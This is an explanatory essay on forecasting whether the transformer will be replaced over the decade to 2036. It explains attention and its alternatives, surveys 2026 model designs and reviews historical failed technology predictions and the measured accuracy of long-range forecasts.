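# Forecasting AI architecture change over a decade: why technology predictions fail and how to state what is possible

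## What an AI architecture is and what a forecast about one contains

An AI architecture is the design of a model's layers and of how information passes between them. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, and it has been the leading architecture for language models since soon afterward. Researchers have proposed many successors. Forecasting architecture change means saying whether one of them will replace the transformer, by when, and with what confidence. A ten-year forecast made at the end of 2026 extends to 2036, a period slightly longer than the transformer's history so far.

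Training, scale and hardware also affect how well a model performs, and people often confuse them with architecture. Training is the data and procedure that set the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next has exactly the same architecture as the earlier Qwen3-Next, but the Qwen team trained it further, and it then beat much larger models on coding tests (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 differs from DeepSeek V3 in scale, with the same architecture but about a trillion parameters instead of 671 billion. ZAYA1-8B differs from most models in hardware, because Zyphra trained it on AMD chips and most developers use Nvidia's (Raschka, *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*).

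After comparing ten releases from early 2026, Raschka guessed that differences in quality come mostly from data and training recipes, and that architecture mainly affects running costs. This is a practitioner's judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment. If it is roughly right, a forecast about architecture is of little use for predicting what models will be able to do.

### How information moves along a sequence

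A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Suppose the text so far is "The keys that I left on the table". To continue with "are" rather than "is", the model needs information about "keys" at the position of "table", six words later. Architectures differ mainly in how they carry information from earlier positions to later ones.

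A recurrent neural network, the usual choice for language before the transformer, keeps one vector of fixed size, called the state. At each token it computes a new state from the old state and the new token: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). If six tokens follow the word "keys", information about that word has to survive six updates. The amount of computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. But training is slow because step 500 cannot start until step 499 has finished, which leaves chips built to do thousands of multiplications at once partly idle.

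A transformer stores information about each past token separately instead of compressing it all into one state. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It scores each token so far by taking the dot product of that token's key and the current token's query. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. Information from any earlier token can therefore reach the current one in a single step, regardless of distance, and during training the chip can process all positions at once. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately, and the pair of layers repeats, often dozens of times.

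Attention takes a lot of computation because of the number of scores it needs. The Nth token needs N scores, so a text of N tokens needs N(N+1)/2 in all. For each layer and each "head", one of several copies of attention that run side by side, that is about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, two million for 2,000 tokens, and 500 billion for a million tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation for a layer as 2HdN², with H heads and vectors of size d, so doubling the length quadruples the work. When the model generates text, it must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and this cache grows in proportion to the length.

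Linear attention avoids the square by a piece of algebra. In its simplest form it drops the softmax, so that the output for token t is a plain sum of terms (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ over the earlier tokens i. The query is the same in every term and can come out of the sum. The layer therefore adds up the products of values and keys once, in a matrix S, and multiplies S by each new query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and the output is Sₜqₜ.

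S is the same size after a million tokens as after ten. The model is again a recurrent network, but its update is simple enough that a chip can combine many steps into one and compute them in parallel, so training stays fast.

State-space layers, the best known of which is Mamba, reach nearly the same formula from the mathematics of dynamical systems. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, gives the formula for Mamba-2. An early token's contribution to the present output is scaled by how well its stored entry matches the present token's read vector, and by a decay factor for each later token. If every decay factor were 0.9, about half a per cent of an entry would be left after 50 tokens. Mamba layers therefore compute the decay from the input, so that it can be weak at some tokens and strong at others. The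 state still has a fixed size, so it cannot hold all of an arbitrarily long text, and no layer can retrieve a token separately once it has gone into the state.

A hybrid model uses some full attention layers for exact retrieval and layers that need less compute for the rest, so it partly has the drawbacks of both. Attention itself can also be changed to need less compute. Sliding-window attention covers only the most recent tokens, and sparse attention covers a selected few from the whole text.

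Two more terms often come up in discussions of what might succeed the transformer. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward layer into many small networks and runs only a few of them per token. MiniMax's M2 runs 8 of 256, so 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters are active for each token, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). This doesn't change the attention layers, so M2 is still a transformer. A diffusion language model produces text by refining many positions over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. The network that does the refining is often a transformer too.

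### Published designs at the end of 2026

Tan and colleagues listed 59 model releases from 14 families, up to 22 September 2026, and could classify 58 of them. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. These counts overstate the shift away from the plain transformer, because "hybrid" here includes models that only alternate full attention with a sliding window. Only nine of the 27 releases from 2026 combine linear-attention layers with attention, at a ratio of about three to one. Six of those nine are Qwen models, from the company where Tan and colleagues work, so the nine releases reflect far fewer than nine independent decisions. Tan and colleagues also selected which releases to list rather than including all of them.

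A better picture of the front of the field comes from the same survey's second sample, eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. Sorted by the layers that move information along the sequence, they fall out like this:

| Layers | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention throughout | K2-Horizon |
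| Full and sliding-window attention | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Mostly or wholly sparse or compressed attention | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 |
| About three linear-attention layers to one attention layer | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash |

All eleven keep some form of attention over stored tokens. None runs on a recurrent state alone.

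Using three linear layers for each full-attention layer saves memory on long texts. Linear layers have no growing cache, so a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers should need about a quarter of the memory, and *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) measured that reduction at a length of 128,000 tokens. The largest Qwen3.5 model has full attention in 15 of its 60 layers (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). But the ratio seems to be more a convention than a requirement. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examined a Google model with two recurrent layers for each attention layer and an IBM model with nine.

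Releases since the survey closed fit the pattern as far as their designs are known. In November, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) used three to one as its default ratio. On 1 December the Allen Institute for AI released Olmicro, a family of small open hybrids with the same kind of linear layer that Qwen uses, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026). Mistral Large 4 also came out in November. Gölge (2026), in *Machine Learns*, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model that uses 4 of 128 experts per token, but does not say what type of attention it uses.

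All of this concerns developers who publish their architectures. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the flagships that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in November as "API-only, closed-weight models". Customers send in text and get text back, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the model files to count the layers. These laboratories publish little about their flagships' internal design, and the survey's 14 families include no GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

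Outsiders get a partial view of what large labs build from the models those labs release. Google publishes its smaller Gemma models, and in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model with sliding-window attention in some of its layers. These releases can surprise even specialists. Sun, who led the training of a competing model at the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that his team was "pretty surprised" by the structure of gpt-oss. An outside forecaster knows less and should word any claim to reflect that they see only part of the field.

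### MiniMax's reversal

The visible part of an architecture can change quickly, as it did in MiniMax's models. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and so did its successor, M1, released in June. M2, released in October, had full attention in all 62 layers.

The reasons matter to anyone forecasting from benchmark results. Sun reports that during the development of Text-01, the hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the day. At larger scale, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where an answer depends on several facts chained together. The team built a measure of that weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close, but Sun did not trust the measure to hold at the next scale up. The software was also a problem, because linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic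 and did not yet work well with the usual methods for serving many users cheaply.

MiniMax also tried hybrids with sliding-window attention for M2, and here *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives numbers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the hybrid scored 85.6 and full attention 85.5. On one retrieval task at 128,000 tokens the hybrid scored 72 against 90, and on a task of translating from a language that the model meets only in its prompt, 45 against 60. So a forecaster who watched MMLU would have seen nothing at all. (These figures are for sliding windows. For the linear hybrid, MiniMax describes the deficits only in words.)

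Within days, readers were treating this as a general law. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids at the time, recalls that by 29 October "the internet was convinced" that efficient attention was dead. MiniMax (2025) made a much narrower claim in the version it published on 30 October, writing that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it beats full attention in production and that the company was still working on efficient attention.

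In June 2026 MiniMax released M3, in which 57 of 60 layers use sparse attention. In these layers, a small extra component scores the stored text in blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them. The layer attends only to those blocks, about 2,000 tokens, whether the text is ten thousand tokens long or a million. In the company's own measurements on a test model of 109 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues found quality on a par with full attention and 28 times less attention computation per token at a length of a million tokens.

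That makes three designs in about a year and a half. Someone who took each MiniMax release as a sign of where designs were heading would have been wrong twice. Alibaba moved in the opposite direction. Qwen3 used full attention in May 2025, Qwen3-Next tried the three-to-one hybrid that September, and by February 2026 the main Qwen line had adopted the hybrid.

### The parts of a forecast

Sun ends with a forecast that, as growth in computing power slows and texts get longer, "the benefits of linear and sparse attention will gradually emerge". The forecast is sensible, but nobody can score it, because it states a condition and a direction without a date, a probability or a test. One could argue either way about whether M3 fulfilled it eight months later.

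Compare a sentence built for checking. The 80 per cent in it is a placeholder, not an estimate:

> If developers still publish the weights of strong language models in December 2036, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least six of the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index will use attention in at least one layer, according to their published configuration files. This forecast does not cover closed models.

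It has six parts.

- The target is the event or quantity in question, here attention in at least one layer of at least six models out of ten. "Six of ten" is a counting rule. Without one, talk of a "dominant" architecture has no definite meaning.
- The horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it speaks of: ten years.
- The condition is that developers still publish weights. If they stop, the forecast is void, which is different from wrong. A flat assertion about 2036 with no condition and no knowledge to support it is nearer to what the philosopher Karl Popper called prophecy, as opposed to prediction.
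- The probability tells the reader how much room the forecaster leaves for the opposite. At 80 per cent, one such forecast in five should fail.
- The resolution rule is the test that decides the matter, fixed in advance: this index, these files. The example has a hole here, since the index may not exist in 2036 and the sentence names no substitute.
- The exclusions are the matters on which the forecaster expressly makes no claim. Closed models are the obvious one, given how little anyone outside can see. A careful author would add capability, training method and the kinds of layers that sit alongside attention.

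### Three readings of "replaced"

The weakest part of an everyday forecast is usually its target. For example, "The transformer will be replaced" has at least three readings, and judging it against the eleven open-weight models of September 2026 gives a different result under each.

The forecast may mean that leading models will have no attention. By that standard, no change has happened yet, because all eleven of the leading models counted still use it.

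A forecast that attention will be replaced may mean that attention will survive in only a minority of layers. In that sense the replacement is well under way, because the five models with a three-to-one mix already have attention in only about a quarter of their layers. If "attention" means only full attention over the whole text, and not sparse, compressed or sliding-window layers, the count rises from five to ten of the eleven models, with K2-Horizon the only exception.

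The forecast may also mean that a new design with a new name will take over, which depends on what people choose to call things. Raschka surveyed designs from spring 2026 with heavily altered attention and still wrote that "transformers remain the status quo", because the basic recipe descends from the original GPT. Another writer could decline to call a network a transformer if three of every four of its sequence layers are recurrent. A forecast read this way needs a named judge or a list of features that settles the label. Even a public bet that falls due on 1 January 2027 uses the term "Transformer-like", and much depends on how "like" is interpreted.

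Over ten years, different meanings of "replaced" can lead to opposite judgments of the same forecast. Suppose the best models of 2036 use attention in only one layer out of fifty and have a new name. A forecaster who wrote in 2026 that transformers would be "replaced", without defining the word, could claim to have been right, since few layers use attention and the term "transformer" has gone out of use. A critic could show from the same models that the forecast failed, since attention is still in use.

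## Confident technology predictions that proved wrong

Some well-known forecasts used plainer words than "replaced", and later events showed which part of each was wrong. Six documented cases from 1933 to 2016 show four kinds of error, and several cases combine two. The predicted event may happen decades late. The capability may arrive by a different mechanism from the one the forecaster backed. Someone may do what the forecaster called impossible. Or a machine may gain the expected ability while people respond to it in ways the forecaster did not foresee.

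### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester about a quarter of a century's work on transforming atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature signed A. F., summed up his warning to those who looked to such experiments for power: "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

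Rutherford's exact words are uncertain. In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, as quoted in the notes to Szilard's recollections, *England 1933* (1967), he says that scientists could not control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". Another version in circulation limits the claim to the means and knowledge of the time. That more limited claim was correct, so his prediction failed only if he said "ever".

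His reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that split lithium nuclei by firing accelerated protons at them. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons cause a reaction. Accelerating the protons took substantially more energy than the reactions released, according to the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a physics blog post, compares the scheme to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as fuel. No power station today works by firing protons at lithium.

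Rutherford's argument left out the neutron, though the address discussed it. Physicists had discovered it the year before, and A. F.'s report called it "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read a newspaper account of the speech in London. He later recalled realizing, as he crossed a street, that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons would double at each step, so one neutron would lead to about 10²⁴ after 80 steps. Rutherford's argument rested on the energy needed to accelerate protons, but a chain reaction would supply its own particles and wouldn't need that energy.

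Popular accounts tend to end with the expert refuted at a traffic light, leaving out that Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. His first candidate, beryllium, was wrong. He chose it because its published mass suggested that it could break apart and release a neutron, but the comparison also relied on a published mass for helium that turned out to be mistaken. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein works through the patent Szilard applied for in 1934. In its main example, carbon and beryllium exchange single neutrons and bound pairs of neutrons in a chain that never branches and so cannot grow. Szilard also proposed a branching reaction in beryllium, but Wellerstein calculates that each step would absorb energy. Wellerstein concludes that dismissing the patent in 1934 or 1935 would have been completely reasonable.

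In late 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. By July 1939, Lyon was telling newspaper readers about a new way to release atomic energy, which scientists had previously released only in tiny amounts and "at prohibitive expenditure". Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

Rutherford's claim of impossibility was wrong, at least in Eve's version. He understood one method better than almost anyone and extended his verdict on it to every method, including those nobody had thought of yet. Szilard did not foresee fission either, but his idea was conditional. He reasoned that if such an element existed, a large mass of it would sustain a reaction. His mistakes about beryllium did not invalidate the idea because it didn't depend on any particular element.

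### A chess champion within ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, which the journal Operations Research published early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the lecture's four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

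The chess forecast is unusually easy to judge. It has a target, a horizon and a condition, though no probability, and the world championship settles whether it came true. Simon and Newell allowed ten years, and the world champion was still human when that time ended. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the champion, in a six-game match in 1997, about forty years after the forecast. The music forecast is much harder to score because, on a generous reading, it had nearly come true before Simon made it. He told the same audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the result "aesthetically interesting".

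Simon based the forecasts on a handful of working programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". A program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw proved theorems. Others could tell an A from an O, play a fair game of checkers or play rudimentary chess. He warned his listeners that examples were "still very few". The forecast therefore extrapolated to a far harder problem from a few early successes, on problems that researchers had chosen partly because they looked solvable.

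Someone with knowledge of chess could see the difficulty. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page comes from a person who had read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". (The same person remembers the speech as taking place in 1956, which says something about recollections.)

The prediction was wrong mainly about the date, but also about the mechanism. Simon and Newell were studying heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to consider a few promising moves and ignore the rest. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had built for the purpose. It used heuristics to judge those positions, but its search was not humanlike.

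Simon never conceded the point. The year after Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a reference to the chess forecast. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That judgment holds only if one counts the direction of the forecasts and ignores their ten-year deadline.

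### The embryo of an electronic computer

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of connections with adjustable weights, drew even larger claims in 1958. Its output unit added up the weighted signals that reached it and fired if the total exceeded a threshold, and a training procedure changed the weights after wrong answers. In July the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer" and expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

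Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, compares these reports with the demonstration that prompted them. A perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 computer was given pictures of squares on the left or right of the field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The network measured similarity by how much two pictures overlapped, not by their shape. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt told the newspaper that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, but nobody had yet worked out much of what that would require.

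It is partly unclear who made the forecast. Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the popular press had gone about its work like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had written in 1959 that the machine was "capable of having original ideas", and the second New York Times article quotes him by name as saying that translating speech was one difficult step beyond understanding it. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office welcomed the publicity because a government body needs public support. Rosenblatt was open with other researchers about what a single layer could not do, and Olazaran rejects the common story that he oversold his machine and got what he deserved.

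The newspaper reports gave no date, but the one they implied was wrong. A reader in 1958 would hardly have guessed that face recognition and speech translation were half a century away. The reports were also partly wrong about the mechanism. These capabilities did come from descendants of the perceptron, and *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes today's language models as "perceptrons all the way down". But the capabilities came from networks with many layers, and a machine with one trainable layer could not have achieved them. Whether any computer is conscious of its existence is still disputed, and no test fixed in 1958 could settle it.

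### Minsky and Papert on many layers

Marvin Minsky quarrelled with Rosenblatt at conferences. He favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 1969 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved limits on what networks with a single trainable layer could do.

The simplest case is "exclusive or", where a unit with two inputs should fire only if exactly one of them is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, then θ cannot be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong, so no choice of weights and threshold computes "exclusive or".

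A network can compute exclusive-or, firing when exactly one of two inputs is on, if it has one hidden unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. With both input weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, either input alone gives 1, so the output unit fires. Both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not. Researchers knew this well before 1969, but they lacked a procedure for finding the weights of hidden units from examples when a network had thousands of them.

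Whether anyone would find such a procedure was an open question, and Minsky and Papert had no theorem to settle it. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension [from one layer to many] is sterile", but in the same sentence they called it an important research problem to clarify or reject that judgement. They then allowed that someone might discover a "powerful convergence theorem". Olazaran reads these hedges as an insurance policy against later blame. A kinder reading is that they said what they thought and marked it as a guess. Either way, quoting "sterile" alone makes them sound far more certain than they were.

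Minsky and Papert's forecast was about architecture. They doubted that layers of simple units with trained connections would lead to progress, but pointed out that quite simple programs on ordinary computers could recognise the patterns in question.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, told Olazaran much later that their book, *Perceptrons*, had defined the perceptron so narrowly that its proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group was working on. Block also observed that people are bad at some of the book's test problems too. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. But none of these objections provided the missing training procedure,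 and a sceptic in 1969 could fairly point to the lack of results.

In the 1980s, researchers showed that back-propagation could train hidden units. The method works backwards from the error at the output to compute how much each weight contributed to it. It isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, so researchers never obtained the convergence theorem in the form that Minsky and Papert had thought necessary, but networks learned useful things without it. Every standard transformer now contains small multilayer perceptrons, its feed-forward layers. The 1969 theorems still hold, but the judgement attached to them was a mistaken claim of impossibility, much like Rutherford's.

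A forecast like this can also affect its own outcome. If funders believe a design is sterile, few people work on it, and the lack of results then looks like confirmation. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort going to neural networks. It is uncertain how much the book had this effect. Marvin Denicoff, who was at the Office of Naval Research through the 1960s, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger grants well before the book appeared, and two other leading groups had already moved to other work. Yovits thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. The book seems to have been the final contributor to the field's decline rather than the only cause. Still, for about fifteen years, anyone checking the forecast against published results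 would have judged it correct.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Unlike Minsky and Papert, who expected little from an architecture that later succeeded, Japan's government backed one that lost out. In October 1981 it announced a national project to develop what *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) describes as "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". The work ran for ten years from 1982 at a new institute under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Reviewing the project at its end, Shapiro (1992) recalls that it aimed to develop integrated hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next decade, which the planners expected to be "Knowledge Information Processing".

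The design followed from that expectation. In logic programming languages, of which Prolog is the best known, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent without being told how to search. Such a search has many branches, which separate processors can explore at the same time. A computer with hundreds of processors and hardware designed for logic therefore seemed the natural choice if most computing was going to be reasoning over stored knowledge.

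Other people made more confident forecasts about the project. In a 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck predicted that the project would largely succeed, and that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a similar effort. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that "the real impact" would be on personal computers, not mainframes or supercomputers.

The institute built parallel logic machines, but hardly anyone outside it adopted them. General-purpose microprocessors got faster every year and sold in such numbers that special machines could not keep up, and most programmers had no use for Prolog. A 1992 New York Times story (reprinted in San José State University's history of the project) reported that the project had cost about $400 million and missed its goals. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi said in the story. Now critics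 at home and abroad complained that the project had fallen short.

Here the mechanism failed. Part of the original ambition was software that would work out what a user wanted and then do it, and people now ask this of language models every day. It arrived some thirty years after the project ended, on chips built for multiplying large arrays of numbers, from networks that learned from text and contain no hand-written rules of logic. The planners had a fair idea of what people would want from computers and backed the wrong way of computing it. ("Architecture" in their case covered the hardware and the programming language too, so it is wider than the design of a neural network's layers.)

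A research plan differs from a forecast, and a government may reasonably fund a project that is unlikely to succeed. The project also aimed to produce original research, partly to refute the charge that Japan only exploited ideas from abroad, and it did better at this than its commercial record suggests.

### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularise back-propagation, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Radiology scans are images, and neural networks had improved very quickly at recognising images since 2012.

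Hinton made two forecasts here, one about software and one about work. The first was partly right. Programs have matched or beaten radiologists in tests on particular tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan, but by 2021, when the five years ran out, no program could do all of a radiologist's reading. The second forecast was much less accurate. In September 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Training takes about five years, so most of the doctors who took those places were still training when Hinton's ten years ended in November 2026.

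Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures, and somebody has to take legal responsibility for the report. Faster reading can also increase demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Hinton told Steve Lohr of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Those corrections make his claim about software defensible, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the timing, and following it would have made an existing shortage worse.

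### Quotations without a source

Readers can trace all six predictions to a speech, book or newspaper that gives the reasons behind them, which is not true of most of the best-known examples of failed prediction.

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a speech or letter in which he said it. The likely origin is a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told a shareholders' meeting in 1953 that IBM had shown plans for one machine, the 701, to potential customers, hoping for five orders, and had received eighteen. If so, he was reporting strong sales of a single model rather than predicting the world market for computers.

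No one has found a source showing that Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, declared in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. In 1902 he expressed the opposite view, that the advances of the new century would make all earlier ones look insignificant. There is also no recording or document showing that Bill Gates said in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory, the limit for programs on the first IBM personal computer, ought to be enough for anybody. Gates has denied saying it.

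Quotations like these are poor evidence even when we can't rule them out. Without the context, no one can tell whether the speaker meant this year or forever, one product or a whole industry. Even a genuine speech can lose its context quickly, as Rutherford's did. Two days after the Leicester meeting, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, stated that experiments "had proved" the hopes to be moonshine. It omitted Rutherford's reasons and presented his opinion about the future as a laboratory result.

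### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

These six stories show that confident experts are sometimes wrong about technology, but not how often. Suppose experts made 1,000 confident forecasts over some period. A writer could pick the same six failures whether 100 or 900 of those forecasts had failed.

Even among failed predictions, the ones people remember are atypical, because they come from famous people and make good quotations. A physicist who called perpetual motion machines moonshine in 1933 made as definite a claim as Rutherford's, but nobody retells it because it was right. The chess player who laughed at Simon's date was also right, and his judgement is remembered only because Simon's forecast became famous.

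Lists of successful predictions have the same defect. In a novel he wrote in 1913, H. G. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933 and described atomic bombs. Szilard read it in 1932 and remembered it when he thought of the chain reaction. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced the discovery early in 1934, so Wells had predicted the date two decades ahead and was off by a few months. But he wrote dozens of books full of future inventions, and people cite this prediction because it came so close.

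Because of the selection problem, the two architecture cases show only that well-informed people have underrated a design that later succeeded and overrated one that later failed. We can't tell from them whether forecasts about architecture fail more often than forecasts about capability, because nobody has counted the correct forecasts of either kind. Measuring a failure rate requires checking every forecast in a set that was fixed before the outcomes were known, such as the hundred that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 about the rest of the century.

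## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, turned to long-range forecasting in the mid-1960s. In *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". After the century ended, Albright had all hundred graded for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The grades give an actual success rate, though only for one pair of forecasters.

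### The hundred innovations for the year 2000

According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight judges from industry and universities independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant something that might still happen, a 4 meant a plain mistake, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred forecasts met this threshold.

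The cut-off is strict enough that one dissenting judge can make a forecast fail. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. Muehlhauser notes that averaging this kind of rating is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

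The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. They agreed most on forecasts with a clear meaning, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Results varied a lot by subject. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. No other field did better than 50 per cent. The worst-rated items included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. (A hundred items in nine fields makes an average of eleven per field, so none of these percentages rests on many forecasts.)

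### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

A score of 45 per cent would be fine if the forecasts had been made at even odds, but terrible if they had been presented as near-certainties. Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual items. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" that each innovation on the list would arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

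Muehlhauser gives two readings of this remark. On the first, they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, and half of those did not, which is extreme overconfidence. By comparison, in the laboratory studies he cites, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

On the second reading, they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a great likelihood, which might mean a 65 to 90 per cent chance. Even at 65 per cent, 90 such items should have produced about 58 successes, so they were still overconfident, but much less so.

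Muehlhauser leans towards the first reading because the same book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on this one, each main-list item must have had a probability above 83 per cent. This argument relies heavily on a loose phrase, but it does rule out the lower part of the second reading.

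Early in the book, Kahn and Wiener deny that it is an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Such denials were common in their circle. They contributed an article to *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus* from a commission on the same subject, and its preface says the aim was less to "predict or prophesy" than to suggest alternative futures. It is still fair to grade the list, because Kahn and Wiener called its items "very likely" and discussed betting odds on the others, and a general denial at the front of a book doesn't cancel a specific claim made later in it.

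### Why published success rates run from 14 to 89 per cent

Albright's count covers one book and one horizon. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but experts produced the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

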